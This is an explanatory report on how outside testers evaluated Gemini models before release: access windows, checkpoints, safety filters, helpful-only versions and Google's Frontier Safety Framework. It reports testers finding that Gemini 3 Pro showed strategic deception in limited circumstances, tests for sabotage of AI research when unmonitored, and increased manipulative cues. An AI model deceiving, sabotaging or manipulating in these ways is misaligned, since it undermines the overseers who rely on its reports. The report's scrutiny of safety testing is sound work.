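# The conditions under which outside testers evaluated Gemini models before release

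## What does outside testing of a Gemini model involve, and where does the evidence come from?

Gemini is the family of large AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops them. Around a major release, the laboratory checks whether the new model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. It also arranges for outside testers, which are organisations Google does not own, to run their own checks. Some outside testers are private and others are governmental, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

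Google cites the testers' findings when it explains why a model is fit to release. How much those findings are worth depends on the terms the testers worked under, and most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Google itself. Google has also disclosed different things about different models, so a fact about one of them does not carry over to the next. Four models matter here:

- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google first previewed in February 2024.
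- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out as an "experimental" model in March 2025, as a preview in April and in general release in June.
- Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.
- Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. At first only a group of "trusted cyber defenders" could use it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* (2026). A post on Google's blog by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, followed on 13 October.

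A preview release is a version that the public can already use but that Google does not yet call generally available. The distinction affects when Google publishes its documents.

### One test from start to finish

Outside tests feed into Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF), the company's protocol for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The first version dates from May 2024, and Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 under 17 April 2026. The protocol is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. An alert threshold set below a CCL serves as an early warning. Google commits to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate", so the framework leaves room for a release without them.

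Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the thresholds work in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set, which put it over the alert threshold. It completed none of the 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL. Google ran these tests itself, while outside testers worked alongside and found something uncomfortable in the tests for deception.

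Google says it chooses outside testers for their knowledge of a field and their experience in evaluating models. It paid them in at least one case, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google then gives the tester access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Development often continues afterward, so the released model can differ from the checkpoint. The testers of Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had what Google calls a "similar earlier version". The access window is the time during which a tester can query the model.

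For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers built situations in which the model could gain by deceiving, scheming or sabotaging. In some, they checked whether the model would mislead a user or developer about its own actions. In others, they imitated AI research inside a laboratory and checked whether the model would sabotage the work when nobody was monitoring it.

The testers told Google they had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists reviewed the evaluations and agreed that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare situations, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. This judgment was consistent with Google's internal tests, in which the model had passed one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness. Google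 decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL and was acceptable for deployment.

In the last step, Google published only a short passage, written in its own words. The passage doesn't give the rate of deception or the number of runs, and it doesn't name the testers. The worrying part of its conclusion came from the testers, while Google added the reassuring part. Both parts may well be right, but readers can't verify either from the passage.

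Tests in other fields took different forms. For chemical and biological risks, testers acted out scenarios and tried to extract useful help from the model. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate" on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. In one evaluation, testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and used their own classification model to count harmful answers. In cybersecurity, testers compared the model's speed with people's.

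In all of these tests, the outside groups used their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, calls this a robustness assessment. It distinguishes this from a confirmatory assessment, in which the outsider checks whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. Google describes only robustness assessments in its account of Gemini 3 Pro's outside testing. Google itself compared the outside results with its own, and said the two were consistent for weapons, cybersecurity and AI research.

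### Filters, refusals and helpful-only models

A tester who asks Gemini for a nerve agent recipe and doesn't get one learns little, because the result has at least three possible explanations, with different consequences for safety.

A safety filter may have blocked or altered the question or the answer. Safety filters are systems separate from the model that act while it runs, either on a question before the model receives it or on an answer before it reaches the tester. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's documents, lists several kinds for Argon, including classifiers, pattern-matching rules and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Google can switch such filters off for a tester without changing the model.

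Or the model itself may have refused. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and because this trained refusal is part of the model, it remains when the filters are off. To remove it, a developer has to supply a different version, called a helpful-only model, which lacks trained refusals and tries to answer whatever it receives.

The model may also fail to answer because it lacks the knowledge, which is the reassuring explanation. Testers can check this directly only with a helpful-only model. With the ordinary model, a tester can try to prompt it past its refusals, but failure shows only that the methods this tester tried did not work.

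Each of the three set-ups measures something different, so none is the "correct" one. Testing with everything switched on measures what an ordinary user could obtain. Testing with only the filters off measures how well the model's own refusals hold. Testing the helpful-only model gives an estimate of what someone could obtain if every safeguard failed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing both with and without safeguards, since a model may look safe only because it is not yet very capable, in which case nobody knows whether its safeguards would hold for a stronger successor.

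Public statements about safeguards are often ambiguous. When Google announced Argon, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that trusted defenders would get the model "without cyber guardrails", according to the Hindustan Times. That could mean that Google turns off some filters, supplies a version that refuses less, or both. Any statement that testers worked with "safeguards off" is ambiguous in the same way.

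### A scale for access

Safeguards are only one part of a tester's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes dividing that access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each next word. It also lets the tester fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the tester chooses. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and change the model's internal activations and fine-tune it towards any goal.

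The depth of testers' access affects how many queries they need to detect rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a black-box tester may need thousands of queries to notice, while a tester with log-probabilities can often estimate the rate from far fewer.

The information dimension covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safeguards. At a minimum, a developer might assure the tester that its internal evaluations do not contradict the tester's findings, as OpenAI once did for the testing organisation METR. It might also describe its methods and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. For time, Charnock and colleagues use the benchmark in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

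They then bundle the dimensions into three access levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that the tester can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, assertions about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds run-time settings and the methods behind internal results | At least 20 business days |
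| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds full internal reports and the detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

"Black-box" access, the lowest level in this scheme, can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. It ranges from the ordinary product to a helpful-only model with visible reasoning. A report that says only that a tester had black-box access to Gemini therefore omits the most important detail, which is where in that range the access fell.

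Charnock and colleagues also argue that the dimensions cannot fully replace one another. More information is of little use to a tester who has no time to read it, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside however much documentation comes with the model. They accept that one dimension can sometimes partly make up for another. For example, log-probabilities can make up for some lost time because the tester needs fewer samples.

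The scheme is based on public documents, and the paper acknowledges that companies may in practice give testers more or less than those documents indicate. The match between the scheme's levels and the EU code is the paper's own interpretation of the code. The scheme also doesn't cover whether the developer can read testers' questions, which testers care about. Under an arrangement called zero logging, Google does not record or keep a tester's prompts or the model's answers.

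### Who the testers are

Google mostly does not name its private testers. Its Gemini 3 Pro report refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether one organisation or several did the work in a given field. The only outside laboratory Google names in connection with a trial is Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether AI models help novices with practical biology. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated that trial, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other companies' models.

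A few weeks later, Isaac and Larter (2025) named three outside testers besides UK AISI in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, a post on DeepMind's website dated 11 December 2025. The post announced a research agreement with UK AISI, which had been testing Google's models since November 2023. Near the end, it mentions that Google also works with "Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more" to test its models, including Gemini 3.

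Apollo Research specialises in deception and scheming by AI models. Isaac and Larter do not say what Vaultis or Dreadnode specialises in, or which firm tested what. Apollo's specialism closely matches the deception findings on Gemini 3 Pro, but Google has not confirmed in either document that the findings came from Apollo. The list of firms is also incomplete, since it includes the words "and more".

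### What each kind of source can prove

A statement by the tester is the strongest evidence, because only the tester could contradict Google from first-hand knowledge. METR, for instance, published its own full report on OpenAI's GPT-5. For Gemini, a much weaker example comes from the government. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This establishes that the institute had access, but not on what terms or what it found.

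The next source is Google's own formal documents. A model card is a short public summary. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available, so users of the preview had only the card. A safety report covers severe risks at length. By thezvi's count, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, while Argon's model card has 14. The report has a general section on independent outside testing, and further ones under weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Documents like these are good evidence of facts that Google is best placed to know, such as which checkpoint it supplied, but weaker evidence of what testers concluded, because there Google is summarising someone else's work on its own product.

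The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several companies about outside testing. Its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes details on time, filters and logging that Google left out of its Gemini 3 Pro report. The entry is based on Google's own answers, which the institute condensed and merged with material from Google's technical report without marking which statements came from which source. The entry does not show that the same terms applied to any later model.

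Statements to the press are the weakest evidence. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) asked Google whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the spokesperson's reply did not address the question. This does not show that neither had received it, because Google's model card from the same month at first omitted outside testing that had taken place. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, the card of 16 April did not mention outside testing, and on 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

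## How long did testers have, and did the testing come before release?

The length of testers' access is public for two of the four Gemini models, in both cases only roughly. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access windows that companies and testers have made public, and 1.5 Pro is the only Gemini model on the list. According to Google's technical report, testers had that model for "a number of weeks".

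The second figure comes from a survey in which the Future of Life Institute asked for the longest continuous access any outside tester had before deployment. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google answered more than three weeks and at most five.

Google did not state in its Gemini 3 Pro report how long testers had access. For Gemini 4 Argon, the press has reported when each group of users got the model, but not how long any tester had it. miclchen's list isn't proof that Google has published nothing else, because an AI model did most of the research for it and it lacks the survey figure for 2.5 Pro.

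Even for 1.5 Pro, it's unclear how much of the testing came before release. The testers had a checkpoint from February 2024, the month Google first previewed the model. If they used it for several weeks, some of their work probably came after the preview began.

### What a longest window leaves out

The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a maximum. If one firm had the model for four weeks and nine others had it for three days each, Google's answer would have been the same. Differences of that kind are plausible, because windows at other companies vary a lot, sometimes within a single release. These examples come from miclchen's list:

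| Model | Developer | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI launched o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, yet METR had twice as long with one as with the other.

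Comparing Google's three to five weeks with the times in the table makes Google look generous and is unfair to the other companies, because the table gives the time that particular testers had, while Google gave its longest window, for a tester it did not name. The Future of Life Institute's survey allows a fairer comparison because it put the same question to several companies. Google's longest window falls between OpenAI's for GPT-5, which was more than two weeks and at most three, and xAI's for Grok 4, which was more than five weeks.

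The EU's benchmark of 20 business days, or four working weeks, falls within Google's range, so even the tester with the most time may have had less than that. Google would not have broken a rule, because the EU published its code in July 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available.

Google's answer covers only how long the tester could query the model, which can differ from how long the tester spent evaluating it. METR, for example, received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model, and had preliminary results on 1 August. The evaluation took three weeks. Google gave testers higher query limits than paying customers and adjusted them to each tester's needs, but it still capped the number of queries, so a tester with five weeks of access could have run short.

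### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The timing of the tests became a subject of public argument in 2025. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models.

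On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It published nothing about safety testing that day. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release. The spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" but no outside testers.

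The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch why the safety information was missing. She said that Google had already run safety tests, but that an experimental release was limited and meant for collecting feedback, and that the model card would come with the production launch. TIME later pointed out that "limited" was an odd description, because Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke.

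Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card accompanied a preview version that PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes as essentially the same model. The card had only a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testing. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

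On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave details of specific evaluations and mentioned the unnamed outside testers. The new card is good evidence that some outside testing had taken place by 28 April, but much weaker evidence about the period before 25 March. Several of the testing periods in the table above were shorter than the twelve days between the two versions of the card, so testers could have done the work in that gap.

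On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it at the time, and the online version now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the late and thin model card and to Google's refusal to tell journalists whether UK AISI had taken part.

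They also rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment and commit to a schedule for its safety reports. For every release, they wanted the testers' names and the exact dates of their work.

Google denied the charge. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The spokesperson said that Google's models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and other outside testers "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

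UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release on 25 March, although anyone who read only that statement would reasonably assume that UK AISI had tested the model before then. Google disclosed the timing to TIME, which had received the same statement. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

TIME paraphrases Google on that last point, which concerns only UK AISI. It gives no date for Apollo, Dreadnode or Vaultis, so the article doesn't show that they too had to wait until after the release.

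The lawmakers had a strong case that Google broke its promises on disclosure. Google took five months to name any outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did so only after journalists had asked more than once. PauseAI considers this an explicit violation of the promise to explain how outsiders take part. Google could reply that the promise, at least in the wording PauseAI quotes, sets no deadline. It could also cite the commitments' exception for sensitive commercial information, which Nolan and Kahn describe, but that defence looks weak because Google gave TIME the names in August.

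The charge about testing before deployment is harder to prove. The words "as appropriate" leave Google a lot of room to decide when an outside evaluation is needed, and PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of this commitment. The charge also depends on whether "deploying" happened on 25 March, before UK AISI had seen the model, or with the general release in June, by which time UK AISI may have finished its evaluation.

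### Can both of Google's statements be true?

Google told the Future of Life Institute that an outside tester had more than three weeks of access before deployment. It told TIME that UK AISI received the model only after the public did. There are two ways both statements could be true, though they seem to conflict.

One possibility is that another tester, such as a private firm, had the model for four weeks before 25 March while UK AISI had to wait. Nothing in TIME's article rules this out. The main reason for doubt is that Google mentioned no such testing in its statement of 2 April or in the first model card. Google was under public criticism at the time, and a month of outside testing would have been a good answer to it. Still, Google may have had reasons to leave it out, such as a promise of confidentiality to its testers.

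Google may instead have used "pre-deployment" to mean "before general availability". More than nine weeks passed between 25 March and the start of June, which is enough time for a window of up to five weeks. In that case, the tester with the longest access could have started after the public did, and Google's survey answer would still be accurate by its own definition.

Google's other statements fit this second reading well. Doshi described the experimental release as a step towards the production launch, and Google tied its technical report to general availability, not to the preview. Google's spokesperson also described UK AISI's work as part of the "development process". UK AISI did not have the model until 25 March, so that process must have continued past that date.

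In the survey, the deepest access that Google gave any outside tester was to a version called "Preview 05-06". If the label refers to 6 May, as it appears to, the public had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. This doesn't settle the matter, because the tester with the deepest access may not have had it for the longest time. But it does show that Google was arranging serious outside tests well after the public had started using the model.

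The second reading is therefore somewhat more likely, though not proven. If it is right, Google's answer was not false, but it is much less reassuring. Most people would take "pre-deployment testing" to mean that somebody checked the model before the public could use it. A test that began in April could still have influenced the version Google released in June, but not the decision to give the model to hundreds of millions of people in March.

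A third possible meaning of "deployment" is use by the company's own staff. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside tests were complete before broad internal deployment, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a similar answer. OpenAI's tests finished after its broad internal deployment. Google's entry has no information on this.

### Gemini 4 Argon's staged release

Google released Argon more cautiously. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, the cyber defenders who got the model on 30 September belong to Google's Fairwind Program, which includes governments and trusted partners.

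Google also said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would collect feedback from testers before a wide release, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It gave no date for the wide release. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* quotes Google as saying "as soon as possible". Digital Trends understood that Google would first finish testing with US agencies and a small pool of partners.

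The wider release came 13 days later, on 13 October. Developers and businesses could pay to use Argon, and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans got it in the Gemini app and Search. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still had no access.

Dragan and Popa's safety post came out about two hours after Google announced the wider release. The long safety report is dated October 2026, so the cyber defenders had Argon before the public had the report.

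There were thus two release decisions, and testers had a different amount of time to influence each. Only findings from before 30 September could affect the first, which carried its own risks because Google gave the cyber defenders a version "without cyber guardrails". The group was small, but its members had fewer restrictions than the paying public would have two weeks later.

Findings from the following 13 days could still affect the second decision. Those 13 days contain nine weekdays, counting 30 September. A tester who first received Argon then would have had less than half of the EU's 20 business days before paying customers got the model. A tester would have needed access by mid-September to get all 20.

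Some people had Argon before the end of September. When Google announced the model, it reported that early testers had already used it to find a flaw in software that hospitals around the world rely on. This shows that the model was available outside the development team, or at least in wider use, before the announcement. But those testers were examining other software, so their work does not show that anyone outside Google was checking Argon itself for dangerous capabilities at that point.

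UK AISI's timing is also uncertain. According to The Indian Express, Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed on a Monday in October that the institute was "now" testing Argon. The Monday was probably 12 October, which would mean the institute was still testing the model the day before its wider release to paying customers. Narayan did not say when the testing started or whether Google had any results yet. The institute may have begun weeks earlier and reported its main findings in good time, or it may have just started.

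The staged release in 2026 is still an improvement on that of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, when Google collected feedback on an unfinished model from anyone who wanted to use it. Google gave a vetted group access first in 2026, so testers could report problems before most users encountered them.

The value of that chance depends on how long the restricted stage lasts, and Google did not commit to a minimum. In those 13 days, Google had to gather the feedback, decide what to change and publish the long safety report. Testers who wanted their findings to influence the wider release had to deliver them early enough for Google to act on them, so they probably had less than 13 days to test.

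## Which version of the model did testers receive?

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one of the three older models whose tested version outsiders can identify exactly. The tester with the deepest access had "Preview 05-06", according to the Future of Life Institute, though other testers may have had other versions. The public had the same version, which *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, an updated Google model card, lists as the latest. The card also renames the previous preview "Experimental (03-25)", which supports PauseAI's claim that the April preview was essentially the March model.

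Preview 05-06 was public, so other researchers could check a tester's findings on it as far as Google's filters allowed. But those findings don't necessarily apply to the version people had been using since March, and the general release in June may also have differed.

Testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro received a checkpoint from February 2024, but Google didn't give the exact date. They queried it through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The version of Gemini 3 Pro that testers received was described as "a similar earlier version", with no date, so it could have been days or months older than the released model.

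The general section on outside testing in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the place to look for which version of Argon testers received. Press coverage of the launch doesn't identify the checkpoint, but The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google said on 30 September it would still "iterate on guardrails" before the wider release. So a tester who examined Argon in September may have faced different safeguards from a customer in mid-October, even if the underlying model was the same.

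### Why testers get an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. Google may produce several candidate versions during this process.

If testers waited for the final candidate, Google would have to either delay the release or receive their findings too late to act on them. Giving testers an earlier checkpoint leaves Google time to retrain the model or add filters, but each of these changes makes the released model less like the one they tested.

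Other developers have also given outside testers early versions of their models. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators of that model received "an early version of the checkpoint". The Future of Life Institute reports that UK AISI had an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers can still connect early tests to the final model. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. xAI said the version of Grok 4 it released was the same one it had put through the last round of safety evaluations. Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5's outside testers to summarize their initial findings, so that it could reproduce them and compare the results with its own investigations of both the snapshots and the final versions. Anthropic's approach takes little of the testers' time, since they don't have to test again.

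### How Google carried the results over to Gemini 3 Pro

Google took a less direct route with Gemini 3 Pro. Its argument, as Google presents it, has five steps:

1. Outside testers examined the earlier version. Google ran some of its own dangerous-capability tests on that version too.
2. Google ran more general evaluations on its candidates. These covered areas such as reasoning, coding, languages, efficiency and "model behavior".
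3. From these evaluations, Google concluded that the final version "did not present a material capability change" over the earlier one.
4. Google therefore treated the earlier results as valid for the final version.
5. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google also ran "limited additional testing" on the final version as a precaution. It looked for signs that a full re-evaluation was necessary and didn't find enough evidence that it was.

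The third step is the weak point because Google alone decided that the change was not material, and it published neither its threshold for "material" nor the size of the difference.

Google could easily have given readers some idea of how much the final version differed from the one outside testers received. In cybersecurity, for example, it tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. It reported that the final version solved 11 of the 12 hardest older challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but gave no score for the outside testers' version. Readers would have good reason to accept Google's argument if that version also solved 11, but if it solved 8, they would want to know why Google didn't consider the difference material. Google's biology benchmarks also compare the final version with older models and not with the one outside testers received.

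Such omissions fit thezvi's broader complaint in *Gemini 3* that the safety report withholds key information or makes it hard to understand. Even so, thezvi did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem.

The fifth step is also weaker than it may appear. Google reported only that the extra tests hadn't given it enough reason to start again, not that they showed the two versions to be equally safe. A short round of testing can easily give too little reason to start again, because small changes are hard to detect in small samples.

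Google's approach is reasonably defensible, at least for capabilities, because the gap between the alert thresholds and the CCLs leaves room for a model to improve somewhat between assessments. Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for weapons risks, so a slight improvement late in training probably wouldn't have made it dangerous by Google's standard. But Google had recently changed that standard. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the weapons alert threshold under the previous framework, and at first Google couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the CCL.

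How much depends on the argument varies by type of risk, because Google repeated some of its own tests on the final version:

| Risk | Google's own tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Full set on the earlier version; multiple-choice questions and limited extra tests on the final one | Earlier version |
| Cybersecurity | Several versions, including the final one | Earlier version |
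| Harmful manipulation | Several versions, including the final one | Earlier version |
| AI research | Several versions, including the final one | Earlier version |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Earlier version | Earlier version (tests for deception and sabotage) |

Google wrote in its summary that it ran its "full suite of early warning evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro". A reader of the summary could easily miss that, in two of the five rows, the full tests were on the earlier version.

 

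The last row matters most because it covers the deception that the outside testers found. Google's reassurance that this deception was harmless rested on the model's poor scores for stealth and situational awareness, which also came from the earlier version. Google wrote that it "expected performance to be similar" in the final version, but it published no measurements of deception, stealth or situational awareness for the version it released.

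### Capability and behaviour

Google's argument is much stronger for a model's capability (what it can do at its best) than for its behaviour (what it tends to do).

Some of the outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro concerned capability. In chemistry and biology, testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but gave others minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. Other testers found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. If the final version was about as capable as the one tested, these findings probably still held.

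The deception finding and the low rate of harmful answers to the 75,000 prompts both concern behaviour, so neither can be inferred from a comparison of capability scores. A model can start to mislead its users slightly more often and still solve the same coding problems.

Developers can use post-training to change a model's behaviour while leaving it just as able, for example by training it to refuse more requests. Google expected some change after the outside tests, and called their results a baseline for anticipating how safety would improve "as we deploy further mitigations". It may well have been right about refusals, but training a model to refuse dangerous questions doesn't necessarily make it more honest about its own work.

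Google's manipulation tests show that a model's behaviour can change without a measurable change in its capability. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google only asked the model to help a user reach a decision. Yet in a study with 610 participants, Google found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models manipulated people. The tests compared two separate models, so they don't show how much behaviour changes in the last weeks of training.

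Google says its general evaluations included "model behavior", so it might have noticed a serious change. But it didn't explain what those evaluations measured, and its published conclusion mentions only capability. Repeating the outside testers' deception tests on the final version would have been a more convincing check. Google describes a review of those tests by its specialists but doesn't mention repeating them.

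### When Google must assess a later version again

Gemini 3 Pro came under version 3 of the FSF, from September 2025, in which Google committed to assessing new frontier models for their first external deployment. Google would also assess later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", since such a change might undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

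In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google turned that rationale into a second condition. A later version of a model needs another full assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could materially undermine the case for accepting the risks. This can be sensible, since a model that has become much better at translating Finnish may be no more dangerous than before. But Google now has to make a second judgment, again without a published numerical threshold. It may run lightweight versions of its early warning tests to help it decide, but it doesn't promise to.

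The new rule is better in one respect, because Google now compares each later version of a model with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment. If Google compared each version only with the one just before it, ten small improvements could each look immaterial but together produce a much more capable model.

Neither rule makes a change in behaviour a reason for a new assessment. Version 3 did include "model behavior" in its list of things to evaluate. Version 3.1 instead mentions a model's provenance, size, modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) and scores on general benchmarks. These are only examples, so Google may still check behaviour.

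Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant risks that may arise below a CCL. If a model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, Google will periodically assess the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, and may consider the model's behaviour in these assessments.

That route could matter for Argon, because thezvi quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching this TCL and the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological information. Argon has less room for error than Gemini 3 Pro had, so a small difference between the tested and released versions could matter more.

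Neither version of the FSF requires outside testers to retest a model when it changes. Google can also skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, when its internal governance body finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

Two weeks after Argon's wide release, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which builds on Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google planned to give it first to a select group of cybersecurity experts. Carbon scored 71% on CWE-bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, against 68% for Argon, and in Google's internal tests it made about half as many unsupported claims.

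If Google counts Carbon as a new frontier model, it has to assess the model fully before the first external deployment, unless the exception applies. If it counts Carbon as a later version of Argon, it first has to decide whether gains like those three percentage points are material. The drop in unsupported claims is a change in behaviour, so neither it nor an equally large rise would by itself require a new assessment.

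## Which safeguards were off, and how deep did the access go?

Google has disclosed some of the safeguard settings for two older models. Testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a chat interface and an API, and could turn the safety filters down or off themselves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access it gave any outside tester was black-box access through the API, with the filters disabled.

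Google's description of the 1.5 Pro arrangement covers the testers as a group, but its answer about 2.5 Pro covers only those with the most access, so others may have worked with the filters on. Google also didn't say whether testers could switch the filters on and off. Being able to switch them would have let testers send the same question both ways and see how much the filters contribute.

In its account of the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google doesn't give the settings for any of them.

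| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (deepest access) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Chat and API | API | Not stated |
| Safety filters | Testers could turn them down or off | Off | Not stated |
| Helpful-only version | None mentioned | No | None mentioned |
| Query limits | Not stated | Higher than the public's, but capped | Not stated |
| Weights, activations, fine-tuning | No | No | Not stated |

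Google may well have turned the filters off for Gemini 3 Pro too. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model. OpenAI called this common practice in tests of dangerous capabilities, but that is only weak evidence of what Google did for Gemini 3 Pro.

"Filters off" is also less precise than it used to be. Argon's safeguards include classifiers, reasoning monitors and what thezvi lists as "introspection probes". Google also watches for misuse after launch and acts against accounts, so a tester who sends hundreds of questions about weapons might need to be exempt from account enforcement as well as from the filters.

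### What remains when the filters are off

Turning off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. No source on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro or 3 Pro reports that a private tester received a helpful-only version.

For 2.5 Pro, Google's survey answer implies that no outside tester had a helpful-only version. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the highest level of technical access they gave outside testers, and a helpful-only version would have ranked above an ordinary model with its filters disabled. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai all reported giving outsiders a helpful-only version or a base model, meaning one without training to refuse. These are the companies' own answers, and xAI didn't name its testers, so outsiders can't easily check them.

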